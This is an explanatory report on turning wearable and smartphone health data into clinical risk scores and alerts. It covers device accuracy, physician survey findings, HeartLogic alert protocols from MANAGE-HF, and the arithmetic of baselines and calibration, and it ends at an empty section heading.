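# Risk scores from wearable and smartphone data: designing decision support that clinicians can act on

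## The data, the scores and the clinicians who receive them

Smartwatches, phones and home sensors record heart rate, movement, sleep and other signs of health during daily life. Data that patients record this way, outside the clinic, are called patient-generated health data. A risk score uses these data to estimate how likely a specific event is within a set time, such as a hospital admission for heart failure in the next 30 days or a relapse of severe depression in the next two weeks. The estimate comes from a model, often machine-learning software that has found patterns in earlier patients' data that tended to come before the event. The scores matter most for people with long-term illnesses, who may see a doctor only every few months and can get much worse between visits. A score helps such a patient only if a clinician sees it in time and acts differently because of it.

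### What the devices record

Watches and rings get most of their readings from an optical sensor and a motion sensor. The optical sensor uses a technique called photoplethysmography, which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. This amount rises and falls with each pulse of blood, and software uses it to estimate heart rate, variation in the time between beats, breathing rate and blood oxygen level. The motion sensor, an accelerometer, is used to track steps and activity, and software combines its readings with the pulse signal to estimate sleep. Many newer watches can also take an electrocardiogram (ECG), an electrical tracing of the heart's rhythm, but only for about 30 seconds at a time while the wearer touches the watch with the other hand.

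Brands differ in how often they provide readings. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) compares eight makers and lists resting heart rate every second for Polar and Whoop devices, but every five minutes for Apple, Oura and Samsung. Heart rate readings at rest are usually within about two beats a minute of an ECG, but become less reliable as the wearer moves. Blood oxygen readings are less accurate. Against medical oximeters, the Apple Watch had 95% limits of agreement from −2.7 to 5.9 percentage points, with outliers of up to 15. Most people's normal reading is between 95% and 99%, so an error of that size can put a sick patient's reading in the normal range.

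Patches stick to the chest and record continuously for days or weeks. One patch tested in patients with heart failure measures the ECG, movement, skin temperature and the skin's resistance to a small electric current. Patients may also have a blood pressure cuff and scales at home.

Phones add data about behaviour. Through passive sensing, which requires nothing of the patient, a phone can log location, movement, calls, screen time, and when and how often its owner unlocks it. Phones can also collect data actively, by asking the patient to answer a few questions about mood or symptoms on the screen. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used phone sensors alone, most of them in mental health. The median study had 52 participants and ran for eight weeks, which is little data for predicting an event as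 infrequent as a relapse.

### Consumer devices and prescribed ones

A clinician who prescribes a device, such as a two-week ECG patch, suspects a diagnosis and expects a result. Patients buy consumer devices themselves, often for fitness, with no suspected diagnosis and no clinician expecting the data. The clinician first learns of the readings when the patient shows them on a phone.

US regulation depends more on the maker's intended use than on the hardware. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *General Wellness* (2026), a low-risk wearable may display values, trends and baselines as a wellness product, without the review that medical devices undergo. It loses that status if its outputs prompt specific clinical action, or if the maker intends it to screen for, monitor or send alerts about a disease. A score meant to warn a clinic that heart failure is getting worse therefore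 falls outside the wellness policy. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, so a company that adds AI analysis to another company's watch cannot always tell whether the policy covers its product.

Regulators clear individual features, not whole products, so one watch can have both cleared and uncleared features. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a review for cardiologists, describes the limits of the Apple Watch ECG, which is cleared to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The feature is unsuitable for that purpose when the heart beats between 100 and 150 times a minute. Apple also does not recommend it for people with other known rhythm disorders, and does not intend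 it for anyone under 22. A clinic that uses the result in a risk score for such patients is relying on it outside its cleared use.

### From the wrist to the clinician's screen

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with heart failure wears a smartwatch and weighs herself each morning. Her data pass through eight steps.

1. **Sensing.** Overnight, the watch shines light into her wrist and records the pulse wave.
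2. **Conversion.** The maker's software, whose workings are usually secret, turns the wave into a heart rate of 78 beats a minute.
3. **Transfer.** The watch passes the reading to her phone over Bluetooth, and the phone uploads it to the maker's servers.
4. **Import.** The clinic's software fetches the reading through a programming interface, a gateway by which one program requests data from another.
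5. **Comparison.** The software throws out unusable readings and sets the rest against her personal baseline, her own usual values. Her night-time heart rate is normally 66, her weight is up two kilograms and her steps are down by a third.
6. **Scoring.** The model combines these changes into a risk score: an 18% chance of a hospital admission within 30 days.
7. **Alerting.** The clinic has set its threshold at 15%, so the system sends an alert.
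8. **Display.** A nurse opens the alert in the electronic health record, the system in which the clinic reads results, writes notes and places orders.

Most consumer data never get past the third step. Hughes and colleagues describe them as sitting in "digital silos", visible to the patient in the maker's app but seldom in a form that a clinic can use. Epic and Cerner, two large suppliers of electronic health records, offer modules that bring wearable data into the chart, and the connection can work. *Wearable Technologies in Head and Neck Oncology* describes a 2024 study that tested data transfer in only 20 cancer patients. Apple Watch data from 95% of them reached the record, and an oncologist reviewed the data.

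The pilots in *From Pilot to Practice* delivered patients' data to clinicians as inbox messages, as reports inside the health record, or on a separate dashboard with colour-coded values. Where there were no automatic alerts, staff had to look through the data by hand, and the way they did this varied among nurses and doctors.

### The terms, with one worked example

The examples below all concern the same imaginary clinic. It follows 1,000 people with heart failure for 30 days, and 100 of them end up in hospital.

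| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A model's estimate of how likely a named event is within a stated time | A patient has an 18% chance of admission within 30 days |
| Threshold | The score above which the system alerts someone | At a threshold of 15%, a patient at 18% triggers an alert and a patient at 12% does not |
| Alert | A message to a clinician because a score or reading crossed the threshold | 215 of the 1,000 patients cross 15%, so staff receive 215 alerts |
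| Sensitivity | The share of true deteriorations that the system flags | It flags 80 of the 100 patients who go into hospital: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of stable patients whom the system correctly leaves unflagged | It leaves 765 of the 900 stable patients alone: 85% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that turn out to be true | 80 of the 215 alerts are true: 37% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted and observed risk | Of 50 patients with a score of 20%, about 10 go into hospital |
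| Lead time | The time between an alert and the event it predicts | An alert on 1 March for an admission on 7 March gives six days |

These sensitivity and specificity figures are realistic. Hughes and colleagues report that in LINK-HF, a study in which 100 people with heart failure wore a chest patch, sensitivity was 76% to 88%, specificity was 85%, and alerts came 6.5 days before readmission.

Nearly two alerts in three at the imaginary clinic are false, even though both percentages sound good, because stable patients far outnumber the others and a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. The proportion of false alerts rises as the event gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were to go into hospital, the same model would raise 16 true alerts and 147 false ones, a positive predictive value of 10%. Staff who see that many false alarms start to dismiss all alerts, which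 is known as alert fatigue.

A high positive predictive value can mislead in the other direction. Two very large studies tested whether a watch's irregular-pulse notification meant atrial fibrillation, and Hughes and colleagues give positive predictive values of 84% for the Apple Watch and 98% for Fitbit devices. Only about 0.5% and 1% of wearers, respectively, received a notification. A doctor can use these predictive values to judge how seriously to take a notification, but not to estimate how many people with atrial fibrillation never got one.

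A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reported twice each patient's real risk, the ranking would stay the same, and so would every alert if the threshold were also doubled. But a doctor who read "36%" for a patient whose real risk was 18% might well choose a treatment the patient did not need.

### What physicians do with the data now

The best recent evidence on the clinicians who receive these data and scores comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors. The AMA (2026) and Medscape, a medical news and education company, surveyed 2,222 physicians online between 15 January and 5 March 2026. Of these, 720 were in the United States and about 300 each were in Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. About 60% worked in primary care, and the rest were cardiologists, endocrinologists, neurologists and lung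 specialists. The questions covered only consumer devices, not prescription ones. The AMA gives no response rate, and doctors interested in wearables may have been more willing to answer, so the figures for use are more likely too high than too low.

| Country | Review wearable data at least sometimes | Take clinical action on them at least weekly | Have them in clinical workflows | Very or extremely likely to within 12 months |
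|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 89% | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| France | 85% | 28% | 1% | 33% |
| Germany | 87% | 37% | 5% | 38% |
| Spain | 87% | 32% | 2% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 21% | 2% | 17% |
| United States | 86% | 28% | 6% | 18% |

The main finding is the drop from the first column to the third. In the United States, 86% of physicians look at wearable data at least sometimes, but 6% have made them part of their practice's routine. The middle column suggests that the data do influence care, but that physicians see them on a phone the patient happens to bring. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Healthcare Brew that he would not use the data unless they appeared in the health record where he needed them.

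Physicians also review some kinds of data more than others. In the US, 67% review activity data at least sometimes, 62% review heart data and only 21% review "composite insights", measures that a maker combines into a single figure. This category is the closest in the survey to a risk score, and it was the least reviewed in all six countries, by at least 12 percentage points. A clinical score with published validation might fare better than a watchmaker's readiness score, but its developer should expect some of the same suspicion.

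The AMA concludes that the barriers are structural rather than motivational. Evidence from the US and Germany supports this. US billing codes for remote monitoring require an FDA-cleared device and a clinician's plan of care, so clinicians have no dedicated way to charge for reviewing data from a patient's own watch. In Germany, where insurers reimburse approved health apps, 35% of the physicians had prescribed one that uses wearable data. But France also has payment routes, and it has the lowest integration of all.

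The survey's ranking of barriers needs careful reading. The AMA ordered twelve items by the size of the gap between the 85 physicians who had integrated the data and the 2,137 who had not. It did not order them by how much they worry physicians. The ranking runs:

1. discussing the data with patients
2. interpreting them for decisions
3. reviewing raw data
4. trust in the types of data
5. lack of evidence on outcomes
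6. lack of relevance to decisions
7. uncertainty about device accuracy
8. false positives
9. time burden
10. data overload
11. legal liability
12. patient anxiety

Patient anxiety has the highest concern score among non-integrated physicians, 3.3 out of 5, but it ranks last by the gap between the two groups because integrated physicians are nearly as concerned (3.0). Liability ranks eleventh, and 43% of US physicians call it very or extremely concerning.

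Integrated physicians found it more feasible than other physicians did to interpret the data for a decision during a routine visit (3.7 versus 2.5 on a five-point scale) and to discuss the data with patients (4.0 versus 2.8). They also saw more clinical advantage in the data (4.5 versus 3.8) and had more patients asking about them. The two groups rated the influence of payment almost equally (2.4 and 2.3), which does not fit well with a purely structural explanation.

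The survey cannot establish whether training in interpretation would close the gap. Physicians may have become confident by using the data, rather than using it because they were confident. The group that had integrated the data is also small, at 85 physicians, and unusual. Eleven per cent of cardiologists had done so, against 2% of primary care physicians. By a rough calculation, cardiologists make up about four in ten of the 85 but only one in seven of the whole sample. A cardiologist looking at a heart rhythm has an easier job than a family doctor looking at a sleep score, which probably explains some of the difference in confidence.

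### What clinicians at one health system said

Interviews explain some of the reluctance better than five-point scales can. For *Integrating Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices and Patient-Generated Health Data into Clinical Care*, Mak, Kinney and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 professionals between April and June 2022. All worked at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs 172 medical centres for US military veterans. Fifteen were doctors, nurses, dietitians or social workers, and six were wellness staff such as health coaches. Nearly all had helped to hand out Fitbits to veterans, so the group was already sympathetic to wearables.

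The clinicians' questionnaire answers were favorable. Nineteen of the 21 said they would consult a patient's sensor data to see how treatment was going, and only three expected wearables to take a lot of extra time. When they discussed the devices, however, they raised concerns about staffing. One physician described a nurse coordinator who had to answer every question about the devices when "she needs to be dealing with clinical things". Another wanted to be able to turn monitoring features on or off to match the staff available.

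Clinicians objected most sharply to alerts. Several were happy to go through the data with a patient in an appointment, provided they chose when. "I need to be the one that initiates this," one physician said. Another did not want a device to signal that there were data to look at because they already had too much to do. A third worried that physicians might be responsible for readings simply because they were in a portal, even if nobody opened it. One compared consumer data with laboratory tests, where the system notifies the doctor when a result is ready, and more insistently when the value is badly abnormal, a safeguard that consumer data lack.

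The clinical staff also distrusted what Mak and colleagues call "synthetic indices", such as sleep scores, which manufacturers calculate with undisclosed formulas and did not design for diagnosis. The staff accepted step counts, but one physician did not want summary figures without knowing "what goes into them".

Asked to describe an ideal set-up, one physician wanted a summary of the past week's data to arrive automatically the day before an appointment. Others wanted a dashboard inside the health record, or a committee to decide which readings should enter the record and at what thresholds. The weekly summary would suit decisions that can wait for the visit, but it would do little for a patient whose heart failure worsens halfway between appointments three months apart. Based on LINK-HF, the clinic would have about six days to act, so someone would need to receive an alert without requesting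 it. Some interviewees would accept such alerts if they covered only measures that a competent third party had verified as clinically relevant.

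## Choosing the decision and the action a score should trigger

An alert six days before a hospital admission is useful only if someone knows what to do in that time. It is therefore safer to design a score around a decision that clinicians already make than to choose the event that watch data predict best and leave clinicians to work out a use for the score. For instance, a heart failure nurse regularly decides which patients need a higher dose of diuretics, drugs that make the body pass extra fluid as urine. A score for that decision has to predict fluid build-up rather than death within a year, leave time for the drug to work, and reach someone who can prescribe.

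The decision also determines how often a clinician should receive a score. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research, raises this question about an algorithm that uses wearable data to estimate how much time a patient spends in atrial fibrillation. The sensor could support a report every hour or every year. If the decision is whether to start a drug that prevents strokes, one message is enough, sent when the estimate reaches the level at which the clinician would consider prescribing.

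### Six entries to fill in before building the model

A team can write the decision down as a specification with six entries.

1. Which patients? The entry names the people the score is for and those it leaves out, such as patients on dialysis, for whom the usual treatment may be unsafe.
2. Which event, within what time? "Deterioration" is too vague to train a model on or to act on. "Hospital admission for heart failure within 30 days" is specific enough for both.
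3. Which action? This should be a treatment, test or visit that changes the patient's care. "Review the patient" only postpones the decision.
4. Who takes it? The person needs the authority to act as well as the time. A nurse who cannot prescribe has to find a doctor first.
5. By when? The deadline depends on how early the alert comes and how long the treatment takes to work.
6. What happens if nobody does? Someone will be on leave on the day of an alert, so the entry names a second person and the point at which the alert passes to them.

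If the team cannot fill in the third entry, it should not build the alert. The last three entries are easy to neglect because they concern staffing rather than software. But two cardiologists argue, in an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026), that researchers should test all the agreed steps from alert to treatment as the intervention.

### High risk and likely benefit

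A risk score estimates a patient's risk under usual care. A clinician choosing a treatment needs to know how much the treatment would change that risk. The benefit is the risk without the treatment minus the risk with it, and it can be small even when the patient's risk is high.

In a hypothetical example, a man has a 40% chance of admission within 30 days because his heart failure is advanced, and he already takes every drug he can tolerate. A higher diuretic dose would lower his risk to 39%. A woman has an 18% chance because she has been retaining fluid for two weeks, and the same change would lower her risk to 9%. Treating 100 patients like him would prevent one admission, compared with nine for 100 patients like her, yet a list ranked by risk puts him first. He may need a different decision, such as referral for a heart transplant or a conversation about what care he wants, and that decision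 must be specified separately.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Randomised trials address this by comparing similar groups of treated and untreated patients. Past records can be misleading because the outcomes in them already reflect the care patients received. For example, if doctors promptly treated patients with rapid weight gain and so kept them out of hospital, a model trained on those records may underrate rapid weight gain as a danger sign.

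Doctors already use two scores to weigh the benefit and harm of anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates a patient's risk of stroke, which the drugs reduce, and HAS-BLED estimates the risk of major bleeding, which they increase. AHRQ describes an AI system that would use both scores to recommend for or against the drugs. A score for heart failure admissions estimates only the risk that treatment is meant to reduce, so the clinician still has to judge whether more treatment would help and what harm it might do.

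### How the HeartLogic index works

HeartLogic is software in some of Boston Scientific's implanted defibrillators. These devices deliver shocks to stop dangerous heart rhythms. Because they are always in the chest, they can also measure changes that tend to come before a hospital admission for heart failure. The table draws on Boston Scientific's *Alert Management Guide* and on the review *Invasive and Non-Invasive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices for Heart Failure*.

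| Measurement | How the device takes it | Change that may signal worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Third heart sound | A motion sensor picks up vibrations, every 20 minutes | Louder, as pressure in the heart rises |
| First heart sound | The same sensor | Softer, as the heart contracts less strongly |
| Thoracic impedance | Electrical resistance between a lead in the heart and the device, every 2 minutes | Lower, because fluid in the lungs conducts electricity |
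| Breathing | Median rate and depth of breaths over the day | Faster and shallower |
| Night heart rate | Average between midnight and 6 am | Higher |
| Activity | Hours per day that the patient is active | Fewer |

Once a day, the software compares these measurements with the patient's personal baseline from up to three recent months. It looks for changes for the worse, weights them by the patient's current risk and combines them into an index from 0 to 100. The exact formula is secret. The system sends an alert when the index crosses the threshold, normally 16, and repeats it every seven days while the index stays high. The index is not a probability, so a value of 16 does not mean a 16% chance of admission.

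HeartLogic predicted heart failure events with a sensitivity of 70% and a median lead time of 34 days in MultiSENSE, the study of about 900 patients that validated it. Garcia, Gras and colleagues (2025), in *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients*, followed 309 French patients for a year. Deaths and unplanned admissions for heart failure or rhythm problems were 7.2 times as frequent while a patient was in alert as at other times.

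Good prediction did not always give clinicians something useful to do. *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* followed 104 patients, and clinicians judged 60 of 100 alerts clinically meaningful. They already knew about the problem in 12 of the 60. Of the other 48, 43 led to action, so fewer than half of all alerts gave clinicians new information that changed what they did.

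Acting on a correct alert did not always prevent the event either. In the French study, 16 of the 24 unplanned heart failure admissions followed an alert, and clinicians had changed the patient's drugs before 14 of those 16 admissions. The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how many other admissions the drug changes prevented.

When an alert concerns a problem that staff have already dealt with, the Heart Rhythm Society's *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic* advises clinics to consider switching off that specific alert. This advice suits a permanent rhythm disorder better than a heart failure index, which can rise again for a new reason.

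### Matching the lead time to the treatment

An alert has to come early enough for someone to read it, reach the patient, change the treatment and let it work. In the French protocol, staff checked the index once a week. If it was 16 or more and they found no obvious reason for a false alert, they were to raise the diuretic dose by 50% to 100% for three to five days and then reassess the patient. An alert could go unread for seven days. If it then took two days to reach the patient and the higher dose lasted five, the treatment would end 14 days after the alert.

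A weekly check for alerts usually fits HeartLogic. According to Boston Scientific, alerts would have come at least two weeks before 89% of the events the index detected in MultiSENSE. A weekly check would not fit the LINK-HF chest patch, because an alert could wait up to seven days to be seen and the patch's median lead time is 6.5 days. A clinic using the patch would have to check for alerts every day.

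A long lead time causes a different problem, because the patient may still feel well when the clinic calls. Mutirangura, Patel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* that pressure inside the heart can start to rise several weeks before symptoms. A nurse who calls two days after an alert and asks about breathlessness may hear that the patient has none, and so do nothing.

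This seems to have happened with an older type of alert based on thoracic impedance alone. *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* (Assa, Vernooy and van Stipdonk, 2023) reviews the trials, including OptiLink HF, in which clinicians had to contact the patient within two days of an alert and only 30% of alerts led to medical action. Assa and colleagues point out that such alerts came on average 13 days before any symptoms or signs, so a prompt examination may be the wrong next step. They argue that a sufficiently accurate alert should lead straight to a change in treatment, but they doubt that impedance alerts were accurate enough for this to be safe.

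The action a score should trigger depends on the disease. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that narrows the airways, measurable changes may begin 7 to 14 days before a flare-up becomes obvious, according to Boyce and Prybutok (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*. But the benefit they cite, an up to 40% lower risk of hospital admission, comes from treatment within 48 hours of the first symptoms. That evidence doesn't cover treatment started in response to an alert ten days ahead. A clinic could still use such an alert to check that the patient has the right medicines at home and knows when to start them.

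### The alert management guide in MANAGE-HF

The MANAGE-HF study attached a specific action to the HeartLogic alert. *Multiple cArdiac seNsors for mAnaGEment of Heart Failure (MANAGE-HF)* (Hernandez, Albert and colleagues, 2022) reports the first phase, which enrolled 200 patients at about 30 sites in the United States, France and Germany. All had a defibrillator with HeartLogic, mild to moderate symptoms and a heart that pumped out less than 35% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Each patient also had a recent admission or urgent visit, or a high blood level of natriuretic peptides, which the heart releases under strain. Alerts were switched on for every patient, so there was no control group. Boston Scientific sponsored the study.

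The study's steering committee wrote an alert management guide, which Assa and colleagues describe. After an alert, clinicians were to assess the patient and check for reasons not to treat. If they found none, they were to raise the dose of diuretics, intensify treatment with drugs that slow the disease, or do both. If the alert repeated a week later, they were to keep treatment unchanged if the index had fallen since the previous week and escalate again if it had not. The committee stated that a lack of symptoms was no reason to withhold treatment. Boston Scientific's general guide for clinics has no such rule and leaves the action to the clinic's standard of care and the clinician's judgement.

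The study recorded 585 alert cases, or 1.76 per patient per year, and a case lasted 36 days on average. Staff tried to contact the patient after 81% of alerts and succeeded in 93% of those attempts. At the first alert, 64% of patients had at least one symptom of worsening heart failure. The rule about symptoms therefore mattered for the other 36%, for whom a clinician relying on symptoms might have taken no action.

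Clinicians increased treatment in 74% of alert cases, most often with diuretics. Boston Scientific's *MANAGE-HF Study*, a summary on the company's website, reports that they did so within seven days of 54% of weekly alerts. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that clinicians ignored the guide, since it allowed them to hold treatment steady while the index was falling.

The treatment changes appear to have been fairly safe. In 333 patient-years of follow-up, five serious adverse events, including kidney problems, dizziness and fainting, were possibly related to them.

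The evidence that patients benefited is much weaker. Median NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide, fell from 1,316 to 743 picograms per millilitre over 12 months, and Boston Scientific reports 67% fewer heart failure admissions than in the year before the study. But patients had to have been ill recently to qualify, and 61% had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year. People chosen at a bad time tend to improve whatever their doctors do. The index also recovered faster when clinicians increased treatment within two weeks, but the clinicians chose whom to treat, and diuretics remove fluid from the lungs, which directly changes one of the measurements in the index.

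In a 2021 MANAGE-HF substudy in the Heart Failure Society of America's poster library, there were still 76 admissions mainly for heart failure within 30 days of the 585 alert cases, or about 13 per 100. The substudy had no control group, so we can't tell how many admissions there would have been without the alerts.

A second phase was meant to answer that question by randomly assigning patients to have alerts on or off. The trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2017) reproduces, lists the study as complete in July 2020 with 200 participants and contains no results from a randomised phase. Boston Scientific acknowledges in *HeartLogic Performance in Clinical Practice* that the effect on clinical outcomes "has not been established". MANAGE-HF is a good model of how to attach an action to a score, but it does not show that the action keeps patients out of hospital.

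### A recommendation or a bare number

The HeartLogic studies offer only indirect evidence on whether clinicians prefer a recommendation to a score alone. None of them compared clinicians given a recommendation with clinicians given only the score, and they measured what clinicians did rather than what they preferred.

Clinicians in the French study, like those in MANAGE-HF, had a recommended action, the short course of extra diuretics, but they changed treatment after only 40% of alerts. In two-thirds of the cases where they made no change, they considered the patient stable. Under the MANAGE-HF guide, a lack of symptoms was explicitly not a reason to withhold treatment, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The French patients were also less ill, though, and three-quarters had few or no symptoms at the start, so they may have needed less treatment.

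A chart in Boston Scientific's *CASE STUDIES* shows that, even with a detailed guide, MANAGE-HF sites varied widely in which drugs clinicians changed after an alert. AHRQ expects similar variation with AI recommendations in general, depending on how comfortable each clinician is with the algorithm. A recommendation without reasons would probably provoke the same distrust that Mak and colleagues found towards sleep scores. A reasonable design gives the recommended action first, makes the score and its reasons easy to find, and lets the clinician decline the action with a stated reason.

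Clinicians need that option because a fixed recommendation can ignore a patient's other illnesses. Thoracic impedance also falls with a chest infection, so an alert may reflect pneumonia, which extra diuretics do not treat. Mutirangura and colleagues describe a similar problem with pressure sensors implanted in the artery to the lungs. In some patients, particularly those with pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries), the reading overstates the pressure on the left side of the heart, so a doctor who relies on it alone can remove too much fluid.

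The safety results do not cover every patient. The French study excluded people with severe kidney disease, and MANAGE-HF excluded many of them. The five serious events in MANAGE-HF therefore provide little evidence about the risk of extra diuretics for these patients.

A specification can list the exceptions to the action a score triggers and identify who decides when one applies. The list has to be short. In ALLEVIATE-HF, recent drug changes and other medical conditions were the most common reasons high-risk alerts went untreated, and people with heart failure often have both. An exception should therefore send the patient to a doctor the same day rather than close the alert.

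### A completed specification for a heart failure clinic

The specification below is for an imaginary clinic whose patients have HeartLogic defibrillators. The dose comes from the French protocol, and the rules on symptoms and repeat alerts come from MANAGE-HF. The staffing follows a Duke University clinic described in *Heart Failure Remote Monitoring* (Kobe, McVeigh and colleagues, 2023). Nurse practitioners or similar staff there review the alerts and contact patients, and heart failure cardiologists oversee their work. Clinicians at the Duke clinic must respond to every alert or document why they changed nothing.

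No trial has tested these deadlines, but they fit the lead time. If an alert arrives on a Friday evening, the patient starts treatment by Tuesday and finishes a five-day course nine days after the alert. The clinic's cardiologists would have to approve the doses and exceptions before anyone used them.

| Entry | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| Which patients | Adults with heart failure and a HeartLogic defibrillator who have had a heart failure admission in the past 12 months, an urgent visit in the past 90 days or a high natriuretic peptide level. Patients with severe kidney disease or on dialysis follow a separate plan. |
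| Which event, within what time | Hospital admission or outpatient intravenous treatment for worsening heart failure within 30 days. The system sends an alert when the index reaches 16. |
| Which action | Raise the diuretic dose by 50% to 100% for three to five days, even if the patient feels well. Check symptoms, blood pressure, kidney function and blood salts at the end of the course. If the alert repeats after a week, hold treatment steady if the index has fallen and escalate if it has not. Exceptions: signs of infection, low blood pressure, worsening kidney function or a diuretic change in the past week. |
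| Who takes it | The heart failure nurse practitioner on the rota, who can prescribe. If an exception applies, the duty cardiologist decides the same day. |
| By when | Open the alert within one working day. Reach the patient and start treatment within two. |
| What happens if nobody does | An alert still unopened after one working day goes to the deputy nurse practitioner. An alert with no decision after two goes to the duty cardiologist, who must decide that day. If two calls fail, staff ring the patient's emergency contact. Nobody can close an alert without recording an action or a reason for taking none. |

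## From sensor readings to a score: baselines, gaps and device differences

A clinic using HeartLogic has an advantage over one that relies on watches because patients cannot take off an implanted defibrillator. A watch spends hours on a charger, slips loose during exercise and gets new software every autumn. Before a watch-based score can be compared with a threshold, the software must determine which readings are reliable, what is usual for this patient, how far the new readings differ from that baseline and what risk the difference implies. A mistake at any step still produces a precise-looking percentage, and the clinician cannot easily detect it.

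### Signal quality and wear time

Movement, sweat and poor skin contact all distort an ECG taken on a watch. In *From wrist to heart*, a review of AI analysis of ECGs from wearable and portable devices, El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026) report that filtering out bad segments cut false atrial fibrillation alerts by about 22% to 25%. Some tools do not score a poor recording at all. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* describes a stethoscope with a built-in ECG that uses two models. The first checks whether the recording is good enough. If it is, the second estimates the probability that the heart is pumping weakly.

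A device's reported accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers count unreadable recordings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* reviews a study in which the Apple Watch ECG could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. When patients could try again, sensitivity was 94.6% and specificity was 100%. When the researchers counted unclassifiable and poor recordings as errors, the figures fell to 66.2% and 73.4%. Buyers should ask which of these two methods produced an advertised accuracy figure.

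Software also has to work out when the patient was wearing the watch. It usually infers this from the heart rate, which the watch records only while it is worn. Baroudi, Zernicke and colleagues (2025), in *Using Wear Time for the Analysis of Consumer-Grade Wearables’ Data*, divide the minutes with a heart rate by all the minutes in the day, so 1,152 minutes out of 1,440 is 80% wear. Researchers disagree about how long a gap in heart rate data must be before the watch counts as off. *Using an Adult-Designed Wearable for Pediatric Monitoring* counts any gap over two minutes, and cites adult studies that used 60 or 90 minutes.

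The choice of rule can affect step counts far more than average heart rate. In six groups of Fitbit wearers, Baroudi and colleagues compared keeping every day of data with keeping only days of more than 80% wear. Among children with cancer, who wore the device for an average of 9.8 hours a day, the stricter rule changed the average daily step count by almost 2,000. Among people caring for stem-cell transplant patients, who wore it for 20.8 hours, the change was under 15 steps. Average heart rate changed by at most three beats a minute in any group. A step count is a total, so it omits any steps taken while the device is off, whereas an average heart rate may change little when a few hours are missing.

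A score should have a separate wear-time rule for each measurement. In five of the six groups, about 11% of people had enough data to estimate their heart rate while walking but no day complete enough for a step count. A single rule strict enough for step counts would have excluded their heart-rate estimates.

Gaps occur even where staff are on hand to help. *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring* followed 48 hospital patients and obtained 81% of the expected data for heart and breathing rate, 69% for blood oxygen and only 38% for blood pressure. Many patients refused the blood pressure cuff or asked staff to remove it early.

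### A normal reading that is abnormal for the patient

The 70-year-old woman with heart failure now has a night-time heart rate of 78 beats per minute. The usual resting range for adults is 60 to 100, so a rule written for the general population would not flag it. Her own average is 66. Whether a rise of 12 is large for her depends on how much her heart rate varies from night to night. The software measures this with the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The figures below are invented for illustration.

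| Comparison | Average | Standard deviation | How far 78 lies from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 72 | 10 | (78 − 72) / 10 = 0.6 standard deviations |
| Her own last 28 valid nights | 66 | 3 | (78 − 66) / 3 = 4 standard deviations |

Her reading is unremarkable for an adult but far outside her own usual range, since a stable patient would rarely be even three standard deviations from their own average. The same reading would be slightly low for a man whose average is 80.

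The choice of nights for the baseline can undo this advantage. If her heart rate had risen by half a beat a night for 24 nights, the previous 28 nights would include most of the rise, so their average would be about 71 and their standard deviation about 5. Her deviation would shrink from 4 to (78 − 71) / 5, or 1.4, and the software would treat a slow deterioration as her new normal. Ending the baseline period several weeks before the current reading avoids much of this, but a new patient then waits longer for a first score.

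Comparing readings with a baseline also assumes that the patient was well while the software was learning it. A patient who starts monitoring the week after leaving hospital may have a baseline that reflects her illness, so she will seem fine as long as she gets no worse. The score should therefore include both the absolute reading and the deviation from baseline. Treatment can also shift a baseline. A beta blocker, a common heart failure drug that slows the heart, may hide a rise in heart rate, so the software needs the date she started it.

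### From several deviations to one probability

Her weight is also up by two kilograms and her steps are down by a third. A common way to combine such changes is logistic regression, a statistical model that works with odds. In this invented example, her starting risk is 10%, based on her age, kidney function and past admissions in the health record. At that risk, one patient is admitted for every nine who stay at home, so the odds are 1/9. Fitted to data from earlier patients, the model multiplies these odds by 1.5 for a heart rate as far above baseline as hers, by 1.2 for the weight gain and by 1.1 for the fall in steps.

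1/9 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 0.22

Odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 0.22 / 1.22, or 18%. The model has to estimate the three multipliers together because the signals can share a cause. A patient who is retaining fluid gains weight, walks less and has a faster pulse, and a model that treated these as three independent warnings would overstate her risk.

The developer then checks the model's calibration on patients whose data weren't used to build it. Models are often poorly calibrated at a new clinic. If 10% of the patients in the original data were admitted but only 5% are admitted at the new clinic, the simplest correction multiplies everyone's odds by (5/95) / (10/90), or 0.47. Her risk falls from 18% to about 9%, which is below the clinic's 15% threshold, so she no longer triggers an alert. The correction works only if the clinics differ in nothing but their overall admission rate.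 If weight gain is also a weaker warning sign at the new clinic, the developer has to estimate the multipliers again.

### How much wearable data add to the health record

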